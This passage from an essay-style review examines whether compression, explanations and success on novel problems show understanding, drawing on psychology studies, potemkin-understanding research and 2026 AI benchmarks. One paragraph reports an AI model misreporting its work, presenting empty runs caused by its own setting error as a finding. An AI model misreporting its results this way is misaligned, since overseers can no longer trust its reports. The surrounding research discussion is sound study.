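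A receiver that knows the rules of chess can ignore illegal moves. If 30 moves are legal and equally likely, identifying one takes at most 5 bits, whatever the notation. Similarly, although a language model predicts backwards text badly, the sender can encode the text forwards if the receiver has a tool to reverse it.

Often many outputs would be acceptable, as when someone needs a protein with certain properties and doesn't care about its exact sequence. The sender can then try, for example, 64 numbered random seeds and send the number of one that makes the receiver's model produce an acceptable output. If all 64 fail, the sender encodes the original target exactly with arithmetic coding. Sending a seed number takes 6 bits, plus 1 bit to signal which method is in use. If one output in ten is acceptable, the chance that all 64 seeds fail is about 0.1%.

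The value of a component is the number of bits it saves on average. This can show progress that a success rate does not show. A system that has cut the number of plausible answers from a billion to a thousand has saved about 20 bits, even if it still almost always picks the wrong one. But if two components overlap, such as a search engine and a textbook that contain the same fact, whichever one the designer adds first gets credit for the bits that fact saves.

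Qin and Zhang found that adding such components shortened the code in all five small tasks they tried. But the total doesn't include the receiver's own contents. A receiver equipped with Block's list of conversations would need very few bits to reproduce a sensible reply, and so would one with a good model of the subject. The measure therefore describes what a system can do under fixed conditions, but not how it does it.

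### Where people and models draw their categories

Compression can also destroy distinctions that matter. Queloz and Beckmann cite two 2025 studies that look inside networks for evidence on this. In the first, *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues compared how people and language models categorize things. They used classic psychological experiments from the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. Participants had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

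A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar lists lie close together. The researchers used a program to sort nearby words into groups, which matched the human categories well above chance. Some small, older models did as well as much larger ones. But an item's closeness to the name of its category was only weakly related to people's judgments of how typical it was.

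The researchers then scored each way of grouping the words by

complexity + β × distortion,

where complexity is the number of bits that a word's group carries about which word it is, distortion is how spread out the words in each group are, and β sets the balance. Dividing eight words into two groups of four has a complexity of 1 bit, and four groups of two has a complexity of 2 bits but usually less spread. The models' groupings had better scores than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour aggressive compression, while people keep distinctions that are costly by this measure but useful in life.

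The comparison favours the models, though. People have no lists of numbers for "robin" and "penguin", so the researchers had to measure the spread of human categories using the models' numbers. A program that looks for tight groups in those numbers will find tighter ones than people, who weren't using the numbers to form their categories. A person who puts penguins with robins may be responding to eggs and feathers, which might explain more about penguins than the words that tend to appear near "penguin". The result therefore supports the claim that the two sets of categories serve different purposes more strongly than the claim that models compress more than people do.

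### The same picture from two networks

The second study, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* by Kumar, Clune and colleagues, compares networks that produce the same output. It starts from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site generated random variations of them. A small network produced each picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. Over many rounds of selection, visitors arrived at recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

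The researchers trained networks with the same layout to reproduce these images by the standard method, which adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. Because each artificial neuron responds to every position, they could draw its activity as a picture and see how the network built the image.

In the network that visitors had bred, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared early and later neurons built on it. Changing a single connection could open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the conventionally trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and changing a connection usually distorted the whole image. The researchers call the conventional network's structure a "fractured entangled representation" because it handles one regularity in several separate places (fractured) and mixes together things that should be independent (entangled).

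The two networks are equally good compressors by the usual measure, because they encode the same picture equally well and have the same number of connections to store. A better code might use the symmetry inside the first network to shorten it, but no one could tell this from the output. The networks differ when someone asks for a skull with its mouth open, which resembles a "what if" question about the picture.

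These networks are tiny, and each produces only one image. A network that draws a single skull gains nothing by treating the mouth as a separate part, but one that had to draw thousands of faces might. Picbreeder's visitors also kept choosing pictures that varied in interesting ways, which may have favoured networks with separable parts. The claim that large language models have the same disorder is a hypothesis, and the network that learned modular addition shows that conventional training can produce an orderly general rule.

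### Structure that a limited observer can't find

A system can compress well without having the right structure, and it can also fail to compress highly structured data. Computers produce "random" numbers with short programs that start from a secret number. Someone who knows the program and the secret number can reproduce a billion binary digits from a description a few hundred bits long. Anyone else with a realistic amount of computing time can't distinguish a well-designed generator's output from coin tosses, so they need one bit to store each digit.

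Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this limit into the two-part code. They consider only models that run within a given time, and choose the one that gives the shortest total. They call the length of that model epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that time limit can learn from the data. The remaining surprisal is randomness to that observer. Coin tosses and secret-number sequences both have almost no epiplexity and a lot of randomness. A page that repeats 0001 has little of either.

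Separating the two helps to explain why small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. Some of what OpenAI's models fail to predict is presumably arbitrary, such as the names programmers invent. If this accounted for 0.5 of the loss, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be only 16% of the total but 37% of the part that a better model could remove. Nobody knows the true figure, and it would differ for an observer with more time. Epiplexity also depends on the time limit and the type of model allowed, so it measures what a particular kind of learner can get from the data.

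### From many systems to one

Huang and colleagues' line predicts fairly well which of two base models will do better on the study's exams. If the errors around the line are independent and follow a bell curve, a model whose predicted average is 10 points higher will score higher about 99% of the time. With a predicted gap of 2 points, this falls to about 68%. It is therefore reasonable to use how well a model compresses relevant text to estimate the odds that it is competent before testing it. These odds are less reliable for models that differ in later training or tools.

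Compression scores can be badly misleading about a particular subject, because loss is a sum over many predictions. A new medical model might need one bit less than its predecessor for each of 998 notes on common illnesses, but 100 bits more for each of two notes on a rare one. It would be the better compressor, since it would save 798 bits overall. But a doctor whose patient has the rare illness would be better off with the old model, and could find this out only by testing both on cases of that illness.

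## Does a good explanation show competence?

A doctor who wants to know whether a system can handle a rare illness may have too few cases to test it on. She could ask it to explain the illness instead, as people often do when they choose a specialist. Queloz and Beckmann treat a good explanation as a marker of competence, but they limit the claim to "humans at least". Even among humans, some people can explain something without being able to do it, and the reverse also happens.

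### What explaining does for the learner

In 1989 the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues asked students to study worked examples from a mechanics textbook while talking aloud, and then solve similar problems. The four students who did best on the problems had produced about 15 explanations per example, such as why a force in a diagram pointed the way it did, while the four who did worst had produced about three. The better students also noticed more often that they hadn't followed a step. The weaker ones tended to believe they had understood.

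Such a small study can't show whether explaining helps or whether able students explain more. Chi and other colleagues therefore ran an experiment, published in 1994. Fourteen eighth-grade pupils read a passage about blood circulation and explained each sentence to themselves, while ten others read the passage twice. The explainers' test scores rose by about 32 percentage points and the other group's by about 22. Unlike many of the others, all the pupils who explained the most ended up with the correct model, in which blood goes from the heart to the lungs, back to the heart and then round the body. Explaining took longer than reading twice, so the extra time may account for part of the gain.

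Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons of this kind, with almost 6,000 learners. Prompting learners to explain the material to themselves raised their scores by 0.55 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of those who weren't prompted.

Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo (2010) tested one reason why explaining might help. Participants studied eight imaginary robots, four each of two kinds. Three of each kind had a typical body shape, so a rule about bodies was right for six of the eight. A less obvious rule about feet, which were pointed for one kind and flat for the other, was right for all of them. Some participants explained why each robot might belong to its kind, and others described it. The explainers were more likely to discover the rule about feet, while the describers remembered more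 details of individual robots. In the two-part code, the rule about bodies needs another 4 bits in total to identify the exception in each group of four, and the rule about feet needs no corrections. Explaining seems to push people towards rules that cover every case.

Explaining can also mislead people. In 2013 Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder gave people categories in which the obvious pattern had exceptions. Those who had to explain each case kept applying the pattern where it failed, so they made more mistakes than those who only thought aloud. Khalifa and colleagues point out in their review of this research that the benefit of explaining depends on how far the world has patterns.

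These experiments show that explaining builds competence. It is a separate claim that a good explanation shows competence, and the experiments support it only for people who worked out the explanation themselves, because the benefit seems to come from looking for a general rule. Someone who was given the explanation, like the student who memorised the soundness proof, may not have looked for one.

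### Confidence, satisfaction and the sense of understanding

People are poor judges of whether they could explain something. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) first taught participants to use a scale from 1 to 7, with a crossbow as the example. A 7 meant knowing all the parts and how they work together, and a 1 meant knowing little more than what the thing is for. The participants then rated how well they understood a long list of devices, including zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. For a few of these, they went through further steps:

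1. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the device works, and rated their understanding again.
2. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and gave another rating.
3. They read an expert's description and rated how well they had understood the device at the start.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to write an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth". It was much weaker for capital cities, and almost absent for recipes and film plots, so it can't be just a general tendency to boast. People soon notice when they can't name a capital, but they can see the parts of a zip and watch them work, and may mistake this for knowing how they work.

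The experiment is evidence against treating confidence as a sign of understanding, and in favour of asking for the explanation itself. An examiner learns much more by asking someone how a thing works than by asking whether they understand it.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is just as unreliable when people hear an explanation. He traced this partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one could have predicted it. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different outcomes, and each group tended to think the outcome it was given had been the likely one. An explanation of any of these outcomes could have given readers a satisfying feeling that it was inevitable, though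 at most one outcome was real.

Some philosophers think that conscious experience plays a part in understanding. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. She may well understand something new, but she can test this gain, for instance by estimating how many Earths would fit across the Sun. She can't test a mere feeling that an explanation makes sense in the same way.

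Irrelevant detail can also produce this feeling. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of findings in psychology. The bad explanations mostly restated the finding. Some versions of both the good and bad explanations included an irrelevant remark about the brain. The remark raised non-specialists' average rating of the bad explanations from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. It also misled students taking a neuroscience course, but not experts. Khalifa and colleagues add that irrelevant detail from other sciences similarly misleads laypeople when those sciences seem more basic than the one in question.

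This is awkward for the Proxy Hypothesis. A patient needs a quick sign of competence because she can't judge medicine herself, which also makes it hard for her to tell a good explanation from an empty one. She can do better if she can use what she hears, for example by checking whether the doctor's account fits her other symptoms.

### Skill that people can't put into words

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) had people run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose the number of workers, and they had to bring production to a target and keep it there. The computer calculated

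next output = 2 × workforce − last output,

with the workforce in hundreds and the output in thousands of tonnes, and often added or subtracted 1 at random. If the last output was 6 and the manager hires 700 workers, the next will be about 8. If she then keeps the same 700 workers, output falls back to about 6. Someone who believes that more workers simply make more sugar will find this baffling.

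With practice, people got better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Telling them how it worked improved their answers but not their control. Choosing managers by their answers would therefore have selected the wrong people. In a further experiment, instruction did improve control when people also had to talk aloud as they worked. Talking aloud had no effect by itself, so people may need to apply what they have learned, case by case, before it helps.

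The practised managers may have had an inner model that they couldn't put into words, or they may have had no general model. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey (1995) found that people did better in situations they had already met than in new ones, and that much of their behaviour fitted a look-up table of responses that had worked before. If so, the managers' inability to state a rule correctly indicated that they didn't have one, and a manager who relied on remembered cases would be a poor choice to run an unfamiliar factory. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can perform a task they can't explain than that they can be robustly competent at it.

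Experts are a clearer case, because their competence covers a wide range of situations. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the lessons left out about half of the actions and almost three-quarters of the decisions. When an interviewer asked the same surgeons to describe the operation without prompting, they mentioned 44% of the steps, and under careful questioning they mentioned 66%. They could therefore recall much of what they had left out, but they no longer noticed it.

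A long tradition in philosophy holds that some of the deepest understanding can't be put into principles. Aristotle thought that a person with practical wisdom sees what a particular situation requires without applying explicit rules. This seems to be a problem for anyone who connects understanding with compression. Queloz and Beckmann reply that inner models can be tacit. A chess grandmaster's sense of a good position shows in her play even if she can't describe it. They add that tacit models are compressed too, since a wise person doesn't store every detail of every predicament she has met, and they cite her ability to deal with new ones as evidence. Her model predicts which features of a situation matter and which response would help.

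The reply shows that their definition can cover practical wisdom, but the argument from new cases is weaker than it looks. Someone who remembers many cases in full can also handle a new one, if it isn't too different, by copying what worked in the most similar case. The sugar managers apparently did something like this. To show that a wise judge's knowledge is compressed, one would have to find that she handles cases unlike any she remembers, or stores much less than a list of cases would require.

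If tacit models exist, a good explanation is also stronger evidence of competence than a poor one is of incompetence. A surgeon's good account of an operation is some evidence that she can perform it, but a patchy account is only weak evidence that she can't. If the need to teach and justify favours simple principles, as Queloz and Beckmann argue, an examiner should count a poor explanation more heavily against a physicist, who has more need to do both, than against a craftsman.

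### Correct definitions and wrong examples

If a person can define a haiku correctly, most people would trust her to recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is reasonable. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few of them, and each leads to consistent errors. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get her haikus wrong in the same way every time. A few questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a "keystone".

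A machine may misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, so it could pass the keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

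They tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined the concept. It then had to judge whether given examples fit the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it began or ceased to fit. Economics students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

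The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still got about 28% of the classifications wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. (The published figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.) They also failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing an instance and about 40% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at producing instances, failing 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL was the worst, failing 62% of the time.

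The errors could have come from a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, like that of the person who counts 5, 8 and 5. To check, the researchers had models produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an instance. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. Inconsistency therefore explains some of the errors in some models, but much less in others.

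In a more general test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those. A consistent model would have graded about 31% of the answers differently. For example, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", but then marked that answer wrong.

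One objection is that a correct definition isn't enough to show understanding in people either, since they may have memorised it. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than one question. They simulated longer keystones by also requiring several correct classifications, and found that models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further classifications right.

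A more damaging objection is that the researchers did not give people the same tasks. They reply that the models made mistakes that people who understood the concepts would not make, and some of their examples support this. But it is often debatable whether a forum post displays a particular bias, and ordinary people who can define the bias would surely disagree with the experts about some of the posts. The study shows that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in these models, but without human scores it does not show how much weaker that evidence is than it would be for people. The self-grading test has a similar weakness, because a person who marked her own exam a week later would also change her mind about some answers, perhaps through carelessness.

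Some of the tasks are also harder for language models for reasons that have little to do with the concept being tested. Models process text as tokens, which don't correspond to syllables or sounds, so a model could have an accurate concept of a haiku and still miscount its syllables. This would account for errors about rhyme and metre, but not about game theory.

### Stating a rule and following it in newer models

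Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, gives a simpler example. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly, used the same two numbers as an example, and got the right answer. Zhang argues that a model trained to predict text learns to describe procedures and to execute them as separate patterns, and that nothing makes the descriptions guide the execution. Zhang expects the problem to persist in larger models of the same design.

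The diagnosis of how the gap arises is plausible, but later results count against the forecast. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. On algorithmic problems, without reasoning first, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points worse at listing answers than at judging them. When it could reason first, its listing score rose from 67% to 98% and the gap almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 ended with a gap of 3.5 points. Zhang regards written-out reasoning as a way around the problem, not a fix for it. But someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know whether it does the job in the form in which she will use it.

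Small models can fail to apply information they have unless they are reminded to use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used stories in which a character doesn't know something that the reader knows. In a typical story of this kind, a shopper picks up a sealed packet of crisps that have gone mouldy. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly identified what characters knew or didn't know 99.4% of the time. But it chose correctly between two things the character might do next only 28.9% of the time, much worse than guessing. It apparently answered as if the shopper could see the mould. A reminder to consider the character's state of mind raised the score to 63.2%.

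Some of the strongest models of 2026 still fail at many tasks even though they can correctly answer questions about the rules involved. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 160 tasks on a computer or with a simulated robot. Each task had an unusual, invented rule, such as which letter case to use in a message or the order in which to stack objects. In part of the study, models watched a video of a person following the rule, then answered a multiple-choice question about it before attempting the task. On computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered about 97% of the questions correctly and completed 58% of the tasks. On robot tasks, it answered about 98% correctly and completed 20%. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every question about the robot tasks correctly but completed 6% of the tasks.

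These failures differ from those of the model that misapplied the rhyme scheme. GPT-6 Astra knew the rules about equally well in both settings, so its lower success with the robot must come mostly from the difficulty of reading camera images and moving the arms precisely. It resembles the retired surgeon with a tremor, who understands the operation but can't perform it. Knowing the rule still mattered a great deal, because models without it completed at most 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The test may overstate how well the models could explain what they had seen, because choosing the right option is easier than explaining a rule in one's own words.

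### When a model describes its own method

A person who explains how she solved a problem is also describing her own thinking. In 2025 Anthropic examined whether a model's account of its reasoning matches the steps it actually takes. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the answer at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When someone asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

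Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. Its explanation was a correct account of how to add, but not of how the model itself had added. That is all a pupil needs, but someone who wants to predict which sums the model will get wrong needs to know the method it used, because combining a rough estimate with a last digit will fail on different sums from forgetting a carry.

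People make false reports too. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right. They attributed their choice to the quality of the stockings, and when the researchers asked whether position could have influenced them, almost all of them said no. But a person who describes carrying the 1 has usually done it, because she learned the procedure by following the description. The model learned the description and the procedure separately, so its description is weak evidence of the procedure it uses.

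### Why an explanation counts for less from a machine

Few students could memorize good explanations of a whole subject. A language model, however, trains on an enormous amount of text, including thousands of explanations of how to compare decimals or what a haiku is. These explanations are similar, so their wording is easy to predict, and a model saves many bits by learning that wording, whether or not it can compare decimals or write a haiku.

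Models in Mancoridis and colleagues' study defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, so a correct definition was weak evidence that a model could apply the concept. By Bayes' rule, seeing a result can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most one divided by how often the result occurs. Here that limit is 1/0.942, or about 1.06, so a correct definition could raise a 50% chance that a model could apply a given concept to 53% at most. A wrong definition would have been more informative, but the models rarely gave one.

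A person usually can't pick up a clear explanation of an obscure topic without understanding the topic, but a language model may be able to produce one as easily as it explains a familiar topic.

An explanation of something new is better evidence, because no text contains it. Liu and colleagues made up their rules and recorded their own videos, so a model that answered the questions about them must have inferred something from the videos. The doctor at the start would likewise learn little from a textbook account of the rare illness, and more from asking why this patient has a symptom that the textbooks don't mention.

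A reader might value an explanation even if it doesn't show that the writer is competent. If an explanation is an attempt to pass on an inner model, as Queloz and Beckmann propose, it can succeed even when the speaker has no such model. A child could have learned from Claude's instructions for comparing decimals that 9.9 is larger than 9.11, even though Claude kept getting it wrong.

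## What success on hard, unseen problems shows

An agent can copy an explanation or the solution to a familiar problem from someone else. If it solves a problem nobody has posed before, it must have worked something out, though it may have used a crude rule that happened to give the right answer. Problems are therefore most revealing when the agent can't have stored their answers and the likely crude rules fail.

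### New numbers and new situations

Suppose a pupil has learned to multiply whenever a question gives a mass and an acceleration. She can find the force in thousands of questions she has never seen, because only the numbers are new. The Occam bound covers new cases of this familiar kind. If a question asks how hard a child must pull to accelerate a sledge across gravel, her rule gives too small an answer, because the child also has to overcome friction. This question is a distribution shift for her. If an exam contains few questions like it, her average score will barely show that she gets them wrong.

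A harder problem isn't always a better test of whether someone has an inner model, because failing it may be only weak evidence that they lack one. Suppose 10% of people with the model can solve a very hard problem, and 1% of people without it can. If the chance that someone has the model starts at 50%, solving the problem raises it to 91%, but failing lowers it only to 48%. Now take an easy question that 95% of people with the model get right, and 40% of the others. Starting again from 50%, a right answer raises the chance to 70% and a wrong one lowers it to 8%, so the easy question is better at showing that someone lacks the model.

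### Calculating without the concepts

Physics teachers discovered how informative easy questions can be. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, published a multiple-choice test on force and motion that requires no calculation. Each question offers a Newtonian answer alongside answers based on common sense, such as that heavier objects fall faster. Most physics professors at first thought the questions too trivial to be informative, and were then shocked by their own students' results. Average scores, in per cent, included these:

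| Course | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Regular physics, Arizona high schools (612 students) | 27 | 48 |
| Honours physics, Arizona high schools (118) | 33 | 56 |
| Honours physics taught by Wells (30) | 42 | 78 |
| Regular physics, Arizona State University (139) | 52 | 63 |
| Regular physics, Harvard (186) | – | 77 |

The researchers regard a score of 80% as the threshold for thinking in Newtonian terms. They suggest that students below about 60% lack the concepts they need to solve problems effectively. In interviews, students who had the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but students who lacked it quite often chose the right one for a bad reason. So unless a score is very high, it is an upper limit on what the student understands.

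Eric Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, read earlier work by Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun and assumed that his own students would do better. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls that one student asked whether to answer the way he had taught them or the way the student actually thought about these things. Many students who could recite Newton's third law and use it in calculations believed that when a heavy truck hits a light car, the truck exerts a larger force on the car than the car does on the truck.

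Mazur then put two questions about electric circuits in the same exam. The first needed no calculation. Three identical bulbs, A, B and C, are connected in series to a battery, and closing a switch lets the current bypass C. Students had to say whether the brightness of the bulbs, the current from the battery and some other quantities would rise, fall or stay the same. Closing the switch removes a third of the resistance, so the current rises by about half, A and B get brighter, and C goes out. For the second question, students had to find a current and a voltage in a circuit with two batteries by setting up and solving two equations.

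The students averaged 4.9 out of 10 on the question about the bulbs and 6.9 on the calculation, though most physicists would call the bulb question easier. About 39% did substantially worse on the bulbs than on the calculation, and only 9% did substantially better. Some got full marks for the calculation and none for the bulbs. Over 40% thought that closing the switch would not change the current from the battery.

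The calculation was weaker evidence of understanding because students can do it by following a procedure. They can write an equation for each loop of the circuit and solve the equations without any picture of what the current does. The course had taught this procedure, but not one for predicting what happens when someone closes a switch.

More practice with recipes may not improve understanding much. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied Korean students who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, with an average of about 1,500. The number of problems students had solved had little correlation with their conceptual understanding. Every student had solved at least 300, so the study can't show what effect the first few hundred have. *Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual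 understanding in Physics* similarly reports that, among low-performing students who had watched a worked solution to a difficult problem, the ability to solve a matching problem was unrelated to understanding the concepts behind it.

Teaching concepts seems to help students calculate. In 1991 Mazur began to interrupt his lectures with short conceptual questions, which students answered alone, discussed with their neighbours and then answered again. The average gain on the Force Concept Inventory rose from 8 points the year before to 14. He spent less class time on calculation, yet when he reused his 1985 final exam, the average mark rose from 62.7 to 69.4. Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, later moved some of the conceptual questions to new physical situations. About as many students answered and explained these correctly as had answered the original questions correctly after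 discussion. Different students took the exam in 1985, so the teaching may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the results fit the view that an inner model makes students competent at tasks they haven't practised.

### Stored answers and altered questions

A language model may have trained on the very questions that examiners use to test it, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a fraction c of the questions, and gets a fraction p of the others right. Its score is then

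c + (1 − c)p.

If a model has stored half the answers to a test and scores 80%, it can solve only 60% of the questions it hasn't seen. People outside the company that trained the model usually can't find out what share of the answers it has stored.

Examiners can keep the questions secret. For example, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, report top scores only on tasks they have not made public. Examiners can also alter familiar questions. If a model does much worse when only the names and numbers change, it has probably memorised some of the originals.

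Two studies from 2024 used such alterations, though much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. Researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems to match a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did worse on the new ones, which suggests contamination, while the leading models did about as well on both. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. These models seem to have used a crude rule about what to do with numbers in a word problem. They had not simply recalled an answer, because the problem was new.

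The questions may also be faulty. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks and judged three of them flawed, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### A test built for novelty

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test that is hard to pass by recall or by following simple recipes. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what each action does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. When the test appeared in March 2026, leading AI models scored under 1%.

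Scores then rose within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from Google and Anthropic at 99% and 98%.

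On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. OpenAI had complained in the summer that the standard setup discarded a model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that this was why the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn as it played. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires the same setup for every company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

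Both sides had a point, because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system from an embedded one, which is a trained system with access to resources such as tools. The standard score shows how well models perform with the same minimal resources, while the adapted score shows what one model can do with the memory its designers intended it to have. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, even if she were good at working out rules.

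ARC Prize also counts how many actions a player needs, which makes it harder to succeed by trying everything. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The people were members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the count measures how much experience a player needs, but not how much computation.

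The model also kept notes in a compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its plans. In a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". On the standard setup, these notes were one of the main ways the model's discoveries could influence its later moves, so they probably affected how it played. When the model could also write programs, it built small simulations of the games and checked their predictions against what happened. The hybrid views of understanding require an explicit model that generates predictions and guides action, but part of it can be in the notes or programs rather than in the network.

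GPT-6 Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that it can form a working model of an unfamiliar game. However, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. ARC Prize notes that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and does not consider a perfect score proof of general intelligence. Also, if a model has practised on many similar games, a new one is still a familiar kind of game.

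### The same models at work

Epoch AI tested the leading models on a different kind of unfamiliar problem, its own work. Staff gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

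In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who understood the experiment would have suspected the limit first.

Newer models did not close the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65% on these tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, which scored slightly lower on the games, averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

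These trials are limited evidence about understanding. They included few tasks, and a capable person new to Epoch might fail some of them too. Epoch also removed a chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. If testers remove tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always make the models look weak.

A player of these games finds out quickly whether a move worked and can see when a level is complete, while a researcher has to decide which results matter and whether an odd one is a discovery or a mistake. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at tasks requiring judgement. Success at working out the rules of a game may therefore be weak evidence of competence in a field where the goal isn't given.

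### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems guard particularly well against contamination, because the training data can't contain a solution that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. The model must have contributed something other than recall of a finished proof, though the word "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work the mathematicians did.

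An older case shows what else could produce such a success. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the rules state that order and grouping make no difference to "or". The third is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

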